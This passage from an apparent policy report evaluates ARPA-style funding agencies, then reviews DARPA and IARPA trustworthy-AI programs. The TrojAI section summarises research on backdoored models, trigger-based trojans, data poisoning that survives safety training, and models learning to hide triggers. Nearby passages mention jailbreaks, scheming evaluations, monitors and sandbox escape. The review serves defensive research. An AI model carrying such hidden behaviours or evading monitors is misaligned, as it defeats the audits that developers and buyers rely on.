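Some of the program's troubles may have come from outside DARPA. In the 1960s and 1970s a program manager could telephone a researcher, agree on a project and approve the proposal almost as soon as it arrived. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 and related rules made this much harder. Agencies had to advertise every purchase above $10,000 and wait thirty days for bids, and the law limited contact between the officials who awarded contracts and potential bidders. Funding a promising idea, which had sometimes taken days or weeks, increasingly took months.

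Ronald Ohlander, who managed DARPA's work on computer vision for the vehicle, could gather researchers to help write the plan but couldn't discuss who would do which part, because they were now competitors. Another program manager, Paul Losleben, had twice his old budget but felt he was "accomplishing less because I had lost the freedom to build the program". Ohlander minded less because his budget had grown from $14 million to $55 million, which he thought gave him more opportunities than the paperwork took away.

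DARPA's staff found ways around some of the rules. Stephen Squires, a program manager who later ran one of its computing offices, devised a looser kind of solicitation that developed into the broad agency announcement, which DARPA still uses to invite proposals. From 1989, staff could also use agreements called "other transactions".

Most of the testimony against the new rules comes from people who had done well under the old ones. University departments outside the agency's network had complained that it unfairly overlooked them. Competition itself can't have made success impossible, since BBN won the ARPANET contract in a competition. The limits on conversation probably did more harm, because program managers relied on researchers to tell them what was possible. But Gilliam doesn't claim that the vehicle would have succeeded under the old rules, and he points out that universities were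 moving away from applied contracts at the time, while companies were losing interest in long-term research.

### Comparisons with other research

A few researchers have compared DARPA with other funders instead of studying its successes alone. Colatat (2015), in *An organizational perspective to funding science*, asked whether DARPA's money changes whom scientists work with. He drew on 39 interviews with program managers and scientists funded by DARPA, and on the inventions that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had reported to its licensing office. He matched DARPA-funded collaborations with similar ones that had other funding by sorting them all into broad categories and comparing only within each category.

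DARPA-funded research was at least 6.0 percentage points more likely than the matched research to involve a novel collaboration. This fits the interviews, in which people described program managers who designed the research themselves and worked closely with the scientists. It also supports Fuchs's findings on how program managers connect separate researchers.

However, Colatat measured behaviour, and a new collaboration isn't necessarily a better one. His data come from one university and include only work that led someone to report an invention. Matching also can't rule out selection bias, because program managers may prefer scientists who are already looking for new partners.

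Piore, Colatat and Reynolds compare DARPA with the National Science Foundation more broadly in *NSF and DARPA as Models for Research Funding*, and describe their assessment of each model's impact as "very preliminary". Yerger, who cites their work, notes that DARPA does well on patents per award and spending per patent, but he doesn't think agencies with such different missions are comparable on these measures.

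More evidence may come from a project to find out which funding models, including DARPA's, lead to more innovation. IRIS (2023), a research institute at the University of Michigan, announced it with partners at three other institutions. Two of the researchers had co-written a much-discussed *Nature* paper on the decline of disruptive science. The sponsor, Wellcome Leap, funds research in DARPA's style and so has an interest in the answer.

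Defenders of both DARPA and ARPA-E can reply that a few great successes may repay the cost of all the failures, and DARPA's defenders can already point to the internet. If the internet was worth more than everything DARPA has ever spent, and would have come much later without the agency, that would justify DARPA's past budget. It wouldn't show that the next billion dollars will be as productive, or that a new agency with the same rules would have a comparable success.

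They can also say that evaluators look too early and in the wrong places. The ARPANET and its successors grew for about three decades before most people had heard of them, so an evaluation in 1980 would have missed most of their value. Van Atta's anniversary essay credits DARPA with helping to create technical communities in fields such as materials science and computer networking. A count of finished projects would not include these communities. Anyone who relies on either reply should be able to say what evidence would count against DARPA, and by what date.

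### IARPA and ARIA

The public evidence on IARPA is better for individual programs than for the agency as a whole. IARPA's independent evaluators measure whether performers reach their targets, so the Good Judgment Project's win in the forecasting tournament is better supported than most claims about DARPA. But these measurements don't show whether IARPA chose a useful target. The government case study of the tournament is an outside assessment, but it covers one of the agency's best-known successes, so it has the same weakness as the histories of DARPA. Matheny's figure for how many results reached users came from the agency itself. Because the budget is classified, outsiders can't compare the benefits with the cost.

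ARIA is too new for anyone to know whether its research will succeed. The programmes and spending commitments in its latest annual report show that it can start work and find people to fund, but they measure activity rather than results. The Comptroller and Auditor General can check whether ARIA spent its money properly by examining its accounts, but this can't show whether another funder would have achieved more with the same sum.

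Outsiders can judge some of ARIA's methods sooner, by looking at how long it takes to turn an idea into contracts, whether its Programme Directors stop weak projects, and whether it publishes failures as readily as successes. Good results on these points would show that ARIA is following the ARPA model, but not that the model works.

The Act protects ARIA from dissolution until 2032, and a five-year programme that began in 2026 would end in 2031. Ministers may therefore have to decide the agency's future before they know whether anyone will adopt its results. ARIA could make that decision easier by recording now how reviewers rated the proposals it rejected and what became of them. Records like these made most of the useful studies of ARPA-E possible. Roland and Shiman had to use the Freedom of Information Act to get some of their documents on DARPA. ARIA is exempt from the British equivalent,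 so future evaluators will depend heavily on what it chooses to keep and release.

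## What happens to the research when a program ends?

When a DARPA program ends, someone else has to pay for the next stage, and often nobody has agreed to. This is the "valley of death" that ARPA-E's start-ups faced, and the features that let an ARPA program start quickly make it worse. The money stops on a date fixed years earlier, when a prototype may work but still be unreliable or expensive to make. The program manager, who knows the work and has spent years arguing for it, leaves at about the same time. According to *Transitioning DARPA Technology* (Richardson, 2001), a study DARPA commissioned, this turnover makes transition harder, and DARPA has few ways to keep promoting a result after its program ends. The performers move their staff to other contracts, and any knowledge those people never wrote down is soon lost.

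Even a willing customer may have no money ready. Suppose a program gives its final demonstration in June 2027 and impresses the Air Force. The president's budget request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027, would normally have gone to Congress that February. Unless the Air Force can take money from something else, it has to wait for fiscal 2029, which begins in October 2028. The team would need other income for 16 months. The Pentagon's central research office can't easily prevent such gaps, because it has no legal authority to certify the services' budgets, as the Government Accountability Office (GAO) pointed out in February 2026.

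### Ways out of a program

A result can reach users through a government buyer, a company, a technical standard, open-source software or the people the program trained. DARPA describes the first two in an account of its own work. An armed service may adopt a new capability as a "program of record", which has its own place in the budget. Companies may also develop the technology for civilians first and later sell a cheaper version to the military.

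Richardson traced about 50 transitions from the 1990s. About 60 per cent went straight to the military services' buyers, 30 per cent went through companies that spent their own money on development, and 10 per cent went through the services' laboratories. Richardson's team rated the products that came through companies as the most useful on average and those from the laboratories as the least. Companies probably put their own money only into technologies that already looked promising, so the ratings don't show that companies are better at finishing the work.

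The other routes are harder to count because nobody has to buy anything. In January 1983 the ARPANET switched to TCP/IP, a set of communication rules developed with DARPA's money. Any manufacturer could follow them, and the internet still uses them. Open-source software, such as the quadcopter code from HACMS, is free to anyone, though someone has to maintain it. People may advance a field more than any product does. Several engineers from the robot car races that DARPA held between 2004 and 2007 later led Google's work on self-driving cars.

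### How many results find a user?

Ranka, the former DARPA program manager, estimated that 5 or 10 per cent of programs meet their goals and find users. Richardson followed all 18 programs that DARPA started in fiscal 1991, to avoid the usual bias towards famous successes, and found that 12 of them, or 67 per cent, had transitioned. But nine of the 18 either existed specifically to put a technology into use or were consortia in which companies shared the cost. Seven of those nine transitioned, compared with five of the other nine. Five out of nine is 56 per cent, but with so few programs the true rate could be anywhere from about 21 to 86 per cent.

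The two men also counted different things. Richardson included technologies that a major military development program had taken up, even if no soldier had used them yet. His count also depended on how hard his team looked. An earlier list the team compiled from documents and interviews contained only half of the transitions they later found among the 1991 programs.

At the Senate's request, GAO examined the 150 programs that DARPA had successfully completed between fiscal 2010 and 2014. In *Key Factors Drive Transition of Technologies* (2015), GAO concluded that DARPA had had some success in transitioning technologies, but GAO could not give a reliable rate because DARPA defined and assessed transition inconsistently. Even a reliable rate would have overstated DARPA's success, since the 150 programs did not include those it had stopped early.

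The auditors then studied a random sample of ten programs to see what had helped. The two most important factors were military or commercial demand for the planned technology and a link to a research area in which DARPA had a lasting interest. Both were generally visible at the start. Two other factors, active collaboration with likely users and success in meeting clearly defined technical goals, appeared once the work was under way. Ten programs are too few to show how much each factor contributes, but the importance of lasting interest supports the view that DARPA succeeds by backing a family of technologies through several successive programs.

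GAO criticised DARPA for leaving transition to its program managers while giving them little training in it. DARPA says it starts planning for transition before a program begins, but GAO found that DARPA's periodic reviews didn't regularly assess those plans. A plan written in the first year may name a customer who has since lost interest. DARPA had also mostly stayed out of the Defense Department's schemes for moving technology into use, because it found their requirements hard to meet within three to five years.

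GAO recommended that DARPA assess transition plans at its existing milestone reviews, train program managers more, and publish more technical data from completed programs. The Defense Department partly agreed with the first two recommendations and rejected the third, and GAO eventually closed all three as "not implemented". The department argued that DARPA's director already discussed transition throughout a program and that short, tailored training suited program managers who would soon leave. DARPA did move its transition staff into a team that reports directly to the director and deputy director. The department's argument about training is reasonable, but its response on tracking is less convincing. It said DARPA already recorded the final status of each program, although GAO had found those records too inconsistent to use.

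Other parts of the Pentagon have similar trouble with measurement. GAO reported in 2013 that military programs set up to transition technology claimed an average success rate of over 70 per cent. About a quarter of the projects had gone to organisations such as test centres for further development, and most of the programs did not track what happened afterwards. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) recommended that the Pentagon unit of that name, which adapts commercial technology for military use, set performance goals and ways of measuring them. Unlike DARPA, the unit accepted the recommendations.

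### Agreements before the end

A program manager can try to close the gap by getting a future user to sign an agreement before the program ends. A useful agreement specifies what the performers will deliver, which tests it must pass, who will take it over and which year's budget will pay for it. IARPA asks for something similar when an intelligence agency requests a program.

Richardson recommended that DARPA also agree with users on how mature each product should be when it leaves the agency. He rated products on NASA's nine-point scale of technology readiness, which runs from a basic principle to a system proven in operation. Nearly 90 per cent of the successful products had reached at least level 6, a prototype demonstrated in realistic conditions. But many customers complained that DARPA stopped too early. Richardson rated only products that had transitioned, so we can't tell from his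 figure how many others failed because they weren't mature enough.

There is little evidence on how much advance commitments help. The closest evidence comes from a Defense Department fund for technologies that are nearly ready for use. Officials estimated that military users had committed later funding to 88 of the 175 projects begun with 2011 money. GAO found that half of the 44 completed projects it checked had transitioned. These figures don't compare the outcomes of projects with and without commitments. If the projects with commitments did do better, the reason may be that users committed to the strongest ones.

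Advance agreements could also make an ARPA less willing to take risks. A rule that every program needs a signed customer might have stopped the stealth aircraft, which the Air Force did not want at first. A program manager could instead start without a customer and reassess demand at each milestone, as GAO proposed. DARPA could then continue an unwanted program for its scientific value, but only after considering whether anyone would use it.

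### Entrepreneurs, advisers and larger grants

DARPA's Embedded Entrepreneur Initiative helps research teams it funds that want to build a business around their results. When DARPA expanded the scheme, it offered selected teams an average of $250,000 to hire an experienced executive for one or two years, along with mentors and introductions to investors (DARPA, 2021). It has since named five regional business accelerators to give similar help. Teams may be able to get help after their program has closed, since one solicitation reported by Military & Aerospace Electronics invited proposals to commercialize technologies from earlier DARPA programs.

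The scheme addresses a regret of George Heilmeier, who wondered what would have happened if his team had been responsible for the business as well as the technology. DARPA (2025) used his remark in slides about the valley of death. DARPA also has a security motive for the scheme, since it doesn't want hostile governments to buy into companies it helped create.

According to Navy Times (2021), 30 teams in a pilot raised more than $100 million, and DARPA then set out to bring 150 technologies to market in five years. Three years later, DARPA (2024) reported "over 21" new products, services and capabilities. The two figures may not count the same thing, but if they do, DARPA was far behind its target.

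The amounts of money are equally hard to interpret. DARPA said in 2024 that the scheme had helped performers raise over $1 billion in private capital since 2022. A scorecard on its *Commercial Strategy Office* page gives $1.24 billion, but since 2018. The scorecard's total of about $2.9 billion also includes state funds, other government awards and $639.4 million in mergers and acquisitions. Investors' money and government grants can pay for further development, but the price of an acquisition usually goes to the company's previous owners. DARPA also chooses teams with commercial prospects for the scheme, and it reports no comparison with similar teams that had no help.

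ARPA-E's technology-to-market advisers give similar help. The study of the first start-ups ARPA-E funded found no clear commercial advantage, but it can't separate the advisers' effect from the funding's.

ARPA-E also gives some teams it has already funded larger awards through its SCALEUP program. The first two were $19 million to Natron Energy, a battery company, and $5 million to Bridger Photonics for methane detection, according to the Department of Energy's *DOE Announces $24 Million for Commercial Scaling of Battery and Methane Detection* (2020). Canary Media's *ARPA-E's new focus* reported that the program had awarded $70 million to ten companies within nine months. The department later announced another round of more than $63 million. A related program, SCALEUP Ready, had $50 million for each of fiscal 2025 and 2026, and applicants with commercial and financial partners had an advantage,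 according to R&D World.

Natron, which won a $19 million award from the program, opened a plant in Michigan in April 2024 and announced plans for a $1.4 billion factory in North Carolina that would have increased its production 40-fold, but on 27 August 2025 its board decided that its efforts had failed, Construction Dive reported. The company closed a week later under financial and market pressure, with the loss of 95 jobs, according to ESS News' *US sodium ion specialist Natron Energy ceases operations* (2025). The award would have paid for little more than 1 per cent of the planned factory. The program is supposed to take risks, so one failure among ten companies doesn't condemn it. Judging it fairly would require following all ten and some comparable applicants that ARPA-E rejected.

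Research can also be adopted somewhere the funder doesn't want it to be. ARPA-E has given $4.21 billion to more than 1,700 projects and requires performers to manufacture the resulting technology in the United States. *Additional Action Would Assist the Advanced Research Projects Agency* (DOE Office of Inspector General, 2026) found that the agency did not always make the site visits required to oversee this rule. ARPA-E's management agreed to improve. An agency that has moved on to new programs may have little reason to keep visiting the old ones, which makes it hard to enforce conditions or learn what became of the research.

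### Who would adopt an alignment result?

Alignment research has fewer possible customers than batteries do, but some of its results are much easier to adopt. A frontier developer can try a method within a week of reading the paper, without a contract or a factory. The difficulty is usually convincing the developer that the method works on its current models and is worth its engineers' time. A program lasting three to five years may show that a method works only on a model that developers have already replaced, so its manager would need money to repeat the main experiments on newer models just before the program ends.

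AI developers already take up interpretability methods from one another and from outsiders. In 2023 a group of mostly independent researchers and a team at Anthropic separately published work on sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into many features that people can try to interpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind trained their own the following year. But in 2025 DeepMind's researchers reported that sparse autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the same internal activity, and the team gave the method lower priority. A developer considering a new tool would therefore want evidence that it beats the cheapest alternative on a job the developer needs done, such as auditing a model before release. If the tool had to run on every conversation, even a small cost per conversation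 would matter.

A government institute needs much the same evidence, and also access. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, needs a developer's permission to use a tool that reads a model's internal activity. Developers do give outsiders some access. For example, OpenAI's 2024 safety report on its o1 model included results from Apollo Research, an independent organisation that tested the model for scheming. But such tests rely on a model's responses, and letting outsiders inspect its internals is a larger security risk for the developer.

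A regulator could give developers a reason to run the tool themselves. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general models to evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. An interpretability tool might qualify if other laboratories could reproduce its results and its error rates were known. It would also need a written procedure, since a company can't comply with a rule that depends on one researcher's skill at reading graphs. Adoption through a standard is likely to be slow.

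Open-source maintainers are the easiest adopters to reach and the worst paid. TransformerLens, a free software library for interpretability research, needs new code when developers change the design of their models. Without a maintainer, a tool would stop working on new models within a year or two, even if its users liked it. A program could pay for a few years of maintenance after its research ends, at a tiny fraction of its total cost.

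Direct preference optimization, which Stanford researchers published in 2023, is the best example of an outside method that a developer adopted. Developers had been teaching models to give responses that people prefer in two stages. They first trained a separate model to predict people's preferences, then used its scores to train the main model. The Stanford method skips the separate model and trains the main one directly on pairs of better and worse responses. Meta used it for its Llama 3 models and reported in 2024 that it had needed less computing power than the main alternative and worked better. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had already added the method to its open-source training library, so smaller developers could use it too.

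This method saved money and made the product better, so no agency had to help move it from research into use. An alignment method that made a model more honest but slightly less useful would be harder to get adopted. Its designers would need to measure the loss of usefulness on current models and show that the gain in honesty remains after the rest of the developer's training. They would probably also need help from inside the company, because outsiders seldom know the whole training process. AI Forge's company partners may be able to provide this help.

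Other adopters can only encourage the use of a training method. A government institute could test models trained with and without it and publish the difference. A regulator would do better to require a result, such as a maximum rate of deception on an agreed test, than to require the method, because the method might be obsolete before the rule took effect.

In AI safety, mathematical proof is most useful for the ordinary software around a model, such as a program that controls which files an AI agent can open. HACMS had trouble showing that its results were in routine use, but verified encryption software has reached the public. In 2017 Mozilla added code to its Firefox browser from HACL*, an encryption library that researchers in France and at Microsoft had proved correct. The researchers' tools translated the proved source into C, so Mozilla didn't have to adopt an unfamiliar programming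 language. On many computers, the new code was also faster than the code it replaced.

A frontier developer would want the same convenience, and a proof that covers the threat it is worried about. Its engineers would also need to change the component. If every small change required an expert with a doctorate to repair the proof, they would probably switch to something they could maintain. The open-source maintainers of most such software have even less money for experts, so a program should deliver tools that recheck the proof automatically whenever the code changes.

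A government institute might use such a component itself. It runs potentially dangerous models in sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep a program away from other systems, and a verified sandbox would make an escape less likely. The British institute also publishes Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models, which METR adopted in place of its own software. A verified sandbox that worked with Inspect could reach other evaluators without being sold to each one separately. Proofs appeal to regulators because anyone can recheck them without trusting the company that supplied them, but someone still has to judge whether the specification covers the right dangers.

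## What have DARPA and IARPA programs on trustworthy AI achieved?

Since 2017, DARPA and IARPA have run several programs to make AI systems easier to understand, test and trust. These programs produced datasets, software and better-designed experiments, but no reliable way to check a frontier model. Most began with image classifiers, game-playing agents or software for vehicles. Large language models have since made many of their methods outdated, though their ways of testing have remained more useful.

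### Explainable AI

DARPA's Explainable AI program, which ran from 2017 to 2021, tried to produce explanations that would help people decide when to rely on an AI system. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning, who was the program's first manager, and Aha describe two intended users: an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of a system's recommendations to follow up, and an operator who has to decide which missions to give an autonomous vehicle.

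Eleven teams built explainable systems, and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. Some teams modified neural networks so that they learned features people could recognise. Others used more structured models that were easier to follow, or treated the original model as a black box and fitted a simpler model to its behaviour. DARPA appointed the Naval Research Laboratory as the independent evaluator.

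The evaluation plan had people do the same task under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a conventional AI system that couldn't explain its decisions. The last condition was meant to show whether making a system explainable also made it worse at its job. Researchers would measure people's satisfaction, their understanding of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system when they should. These measures can diverge, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong answer may satisfy people and mislead them. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review for the program, has a chapter on such experiments.

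In the first phase, however, the teams chose their own test problems and ran their own experiments, using the laboratory's framework as a template. A team could therefore pick a problem that suited its method, and the results can't show which of the eleven approaches was best.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes a team's attempt to explain the behaviour of an agent they had trained to play Amidar, a video game in which the player covers a board while avoiding enemies. The agent played about as well as a person and dodged enemies at the last moment. The researchers tried to explain its moves by changing one thing at a time, for instance removing an enemy to see whether the agent would still turn west. They couldn't get sensible explanations, and after a lot of debugging they began to suspect that the agent itself was the problem.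 Its score collapsed when they removed enemies or marked part of the board as already visited, although neither change made the game harder. The agent had memorised good moves for familiar positions and had no general strategy, a flaw that an explanation method would have hidden if it always produced a plausible story.

The team's final study used a small battle in the strategy game StarCraft II. Players defended a base with two groups of marines and could hand one group to an AI helper, which was useful in some situations and harmful in others. After seeing the explanations, players understood the helper better and scored higher. The researchers found no significant improvement without the explanations. An earlier version had failed because the game was too complicated to explain in the hour or so that each player had. The players also arrived with firm, often badly mistaken beliefs about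 game AI that were hard to change.

This is evidence that explanations can improve people's decisions as well as their opinion of the system. But the team designed the game so that players would gain from knowing the helper's weaknesses, and it was testing its own explanations. An analyst with thousands of recommendations to check may gain much less from them.

In 2016, DARPA promised on its program page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, that the program would end with a library of software modules. The toolkit has a public website, XAITK, but that doesn't show that people use it. The program's testing methods had not become routine by the year after it ended. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of the previous five years of research, analysed 97 papers that tested explanations on people and found that such tests were still rather sparse and drew on hardly any cognitive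 or social science.

Users can now ask a language model to explain its answer, but the explanation may not describe how the model reached it. The difference between a satisfied user and a well-informed one therefore matters more than it did in 2017.

### Assured Autonomy and GARD

DARPA announced Assured Autonomy in 2017 for vehicles and other machines with components trained on data. Researchers in HACMS had proved properties of hand-written code. A neural network that recognises a runway is harder to verify, because nobody can mathematically define which images show a runway. Assured Autonomy researchers used proofs and simulated tests before a machine was put into use, along with monitors that check it while it operates. One of their test cases was an experimental Boeing system that used a camera and a neural network to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centreline.

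A monitor can limit the harm from a network's mistakes without proof that the network never makes any, but it has to detect the danger in time and have a safe fallback. Stopping is a safe fallback for a taxiing aircraft, but it is less clear what a monitor should do when a language model has been giving subtly bad advice for an hour.

GARD, short for Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception, followed in 2019. It dealt with inputs altered to mislead a model, such as a printed patch that makes an object detector report something that isn't there. Many proposed defences had failed once attackers knew how they worked, so GARD put much of its effort into testing. Its participants released Armory, a testbed for running attacks against defences, and APRICOT, a set of photographs of such patches in real scenes. DARPA also supported the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library that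 IBM had started before the program, so GARD deserves only part of the credit.

For language models, the nearest equivalent is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to break its developer's rules. Many defences for image models assume that the attacker can only change a few pixels or make faint changes. Those defences don't apply directly to jailbreaks, because someone writing a jailbreak can use any words.

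### TrojAI's blind tests

IARPA's TrojAI program looked for trojans, hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model to appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. A classifier with a trojan might read every stop sign correctly except those with a certain sticker. IARPA announced the program in February 2019, started it in 2020, and extended it in 2022 to include removing trojans as well as detecting them. The program focused on buyers who receive a finished model and can't inspect the data or the training.

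The program's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026, in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*) describes the test design. The evaluators, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), trained 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. They normally divided the models for each round into three sets. The performers received the training set, with the answers, and used it to build a detector. They then sent the detector to NIST as a sealed software package. NIST ran it, on a machine without a network connection, against a test set that the performers never saw.

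Teams could submit a new version of their detector about every 12 hours, so they could tune it to the hidden test set by watching its score. NIST kept a separate holdout set to check for this. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 models for training and 100 each for the test and holdout sets. Later rounds often supplied far fewer training models, because a real buyer may have only one or two examples to compare.

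This design avoided the main weakness of the Explainable AI experiments because every team worked on the same problem and none scored its own detector. NIST also published the training sets and let researchers outside the program submit detectors.

The scoring rule needed correction. Each detector gave a probability that a model contained a trojan, and NIST at first scored it by cross-entropy. If a detector gives a clean model a probability *p* of containing a trojan, the penalty is:

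−ln(1 − *p*)

Giving a clean model a 0.6 probability of containing a trojan results in a log loss of 0.92. The loss rises to 4.61 at a probability of 0.99 and to infinity at 1, although a buyer who rejects any model above 0.5 would make the same mistake in all three cases. Teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned to avoid extreme values, but this did not make them any better at finding trojans.

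IARPA therefore made ROC-AUC the main measure. This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen model with a trojan higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose two models with trojans score 0.6 and 0.4, and two clean ones score 0.5 and 0.1. The model with the trojan scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. The new measure rewarded the right skill, which is ranking models with trojans above clean ones. But a buyer still has to choose the score at which to reject a model, and ROC-AUC doesn't show how many false alarms a given cutoff will cause.

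### What the detectors could do

Detectors relied mainly on two methods. **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model. It is fast, and worked best on small models when the detector had clean models for comparison. **Trigger inversion** searches for an input that would set off the hidden behaviour. It needs much more computing power, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method, especially as the models grew.

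Detectors for images often failed on text until the teams largely rebuilt them. Many were sensitive to details such as the learning rate, which suggests that teams had tuned them to a particular round. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining several from one team. That is a reason to keep more than one team in a program, which IARPA did not do in its forecasting tournament after the second year.

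Some false alarms were informative. Ordinary models can learn shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, which an attacker can exploit much like a planted trigger. TrojAI's tools may therefore also help find accidental faults. But this makes the test labels less certain, because a "clean" model may contain a weakness that nobody put there.

Removing a trojan proved harder than the program had hoped. NIST scored attempts on language models by multiplying two fractions: the share of the trojan's success rate that the repair eliminated, and the share of the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, that survived. If a repair cuts the success rate from 100 to 40 per cent and the MMLU score from 0.60 to 0.54, the result is:

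0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

In a leaderboard snapshot from the end of 2024, the best result was 0.52. An entry with the same name as NIST's example code came third of seven, with 0.45. Reese and colleagues say that complete removal without damage to the model remains unsolved, and that a defender can't be sure a repaired model is clean.

### Language models change the problem

TrojAI was planned before language models became the centre of the field, and its test models show how late it reached them.

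| Type of model or task | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models for language tasks | 6,882 | 36% |
| Image classification | 6,790 | 35% |
| Cybersecurity | 2,568 | 13% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | 10% |
| Object detection | 918 | 5% |
| Large language models | 194 | 1% |

Work on large language models became practical after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in February 2023, and the first TrojAI round to use such models came in April 2024. That round had only 12 test models and no holdout set. Four teams scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.

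Those perfect scores may overstate the detectors' abilities. The evaluators lacked the resources to train language models from scratch, so they planted trojans by further training public ones. Reese and colleagues explain that this makes detection significantly easier when a detector can compare the altered model with its original. The round also admitted only trojans that worked more than 95 per cent of the time, though an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly doesn't need it to be that reliable. When evaluators later tried the four best detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, some results fell to the level of guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, though, unreliable triggers had made little difference, with a median fall in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

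How an evaluator plants a trojan can matter as much as how reliably the trojan works. In a separate analysis of models from the April 2024 round, linear probes on the models' internal activity reached an average ROC-AUC of 0.998 when training had placed the unwanted response immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. AuditBench's scores also depended on how the behavior was planted.

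Those results are now dated, and the problem has grown since. The largest TrojAI models had 9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models are thought to have, and the program didn't test reasoning models or AI agents. Reese and colleagues call the traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models because there are so many possible text triggers. A trigger may even be a topic, such as computer science, rather than a fixed phrase.

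They also review work on how easily attackers could plant a trojan and how hard it might be to remove. In one experiment, researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of a model's initial training data, and three of the four kinds of unwanted behaviour they tested persisted after the developer's later training. In another, training models to behave safely sometimes taught them to recognise their triggers better, which hid the trojan.

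The newer auditing methods, which involve questioning a model or training it further, can suit larger models but have so far performed poorly against triggers. Auditors did badly in Taylor and colleagues' auditing game, where the password worked much like a TrojAI trigger. A developer that buys or adapts someone else's model still has no test with a known detection rate for triggers an attacker might choose.

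TrojAI's datasets are probably its most useful legacy. Reese and colleagues say the datasets have become a standard in AI safety research, but admit that outside researchers took part less than IARPA had hoped. They add that other DARPA and IARPA programs are continuing the work. The program manager, the evaluators and the performers helped write the report, so its account of TrojAI's influence is less reliable than the scores from NIST's blind tests.

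### CLARA

DARPA's current attempt to build reliability into AI systems is CLARA. In *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, program manager Grosof (2026) told bidders to assume a June 2026 start. The program tries to combine machine learning, which learns from examples, with automated reasoning, in which software draws conclusions from explicit rules and can show each step.

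CLARA awards are up to $2 million each for a 15-month phase and an optional nine-month extension, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. TA1 performers develop the combined methods and release them as open-source software, while TA2 performers build a library that lets the different methods work together. No organisation can win work in both areas.

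Grosof cites an existing system, DeepProbLog, as an example of what is possible. In a well-known demonstration, a neural network reads two handwritten digits and a logical rule adds them. The researchers tell the system only the correct sum. When its answer is wrong, the system uses the rule to find which digits would have given the correct sum, and adjusts the network to favor those readings. The network thus learns to read digits without anyone labeling them, and a person can check the addition.

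Reasoning of this kind can quickly become too slow. A system would need 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers, more than 10¹⁸⁰, to record the probability of every combination of 600 yes-or-no statements. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, it needs only 60 × 2¹⁰, or 61,440. This reduction requires the groups to be independent, or nearly so, which they may not be in a complicated military or medical problem.

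CLARA's targets are unusually definite for research at this stage:

- **Proof:** the system must be able to prove its outputs automatically, with an error rate no higher than that of the best existing systems.
- **Explanation:** each step of a proof must unfold into no more than ten parts, so that a person can follow it.
- **Combination:** a method must join at least one kind of machine learning to one kind of automated reasoning in the first phase, and add a second kind of machine learning in the next.
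- **Speed:** computing time may grow only as a polynomial of the amount of input, at first for using the system and later for training it as well.

The program will also hold two hackathons, in which TA1 performers use the shared library to solve problems set by separate validators. The validators may be less independent than NIST was in TrojAI, because Grosof's plan lets the validators start early on a general reasoning system that performers could build on. They would then be judging work based partly on their own. Some of the techniques Grosof recommends also come from Ergo, a reasoning system he has published on. DARPA hires program managers for this kind of expertise, but his prior work on Ergo makes outside checks more important.

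A proof in CLARA will be only as reliable as the facts it starts from. One of Grosof's examples is a rule that a weapon must not fire at a target too close to a school bus. A system could prove that it had followed the rule and still hit the bus if it had misidentified the bus as a truck in its camera images. The limit on error rates protects against such mistakes only to the extent that the test cases cover them.

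CLARA will finish in mid-2028 if it keeps to its schedule and uses the optional phase. Performers and validators are to choose together the best existing systems for comparison. TrojAI's experience suggests that they should choose again before each assessment, because a method that beats the best systems of 2026 may be well behind when the program ends.

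## How does AI Forge, the American program for interpretability and control, work?

AI Forge is a program to fund short university projects on making AI systems easier to understand, control and defend. DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the government's standards institute, NIST. Unlike TrojAI or CLARA, AI Forge has no single technical goal, and a council chooses the projects.

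### From one sentence to fifteen challenges

AI Forge began as a sentence in America's AI Action Plan, which the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for DARPA to lead work on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly under deliberate attack. In an earlier policy memo, the Federation of American Scientists had urged the government to include AI assurance and security among the plan's research priorities, and warned that traditional bureaucratic processes could leave federal efforts permanently behind.

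In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 agencies from the intelligence community and the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the report that followed in June, presents 15 challenges as the attendees' consensus, though DARPA doesn't name the companies. The agency plans to revise the list every six months because the research moves quickly.

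DARPA justifies the spending by arguing that companies neglect some of the problems of military and intelligence users because solving them wouldn't be profitable soon. Program manager Matthew Marge added in DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the 1 June announcement, that companies have the models and computing power while universities do the deep research, so work that needs both is hard to do in either place. The argument about neglect is less convincing for interpretability research, which several frontier developers already fund, than for working out what evidence a military certification official would accept, which they have less reason to do.

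The report divides the challenges equally among three "thrusts". Those for interpretability and adversarial robustness are, in simplified form:

| Interpretability | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|
| Find the internal mechanisms that cause a model's decisions | Limit the harm from poisoned training data |
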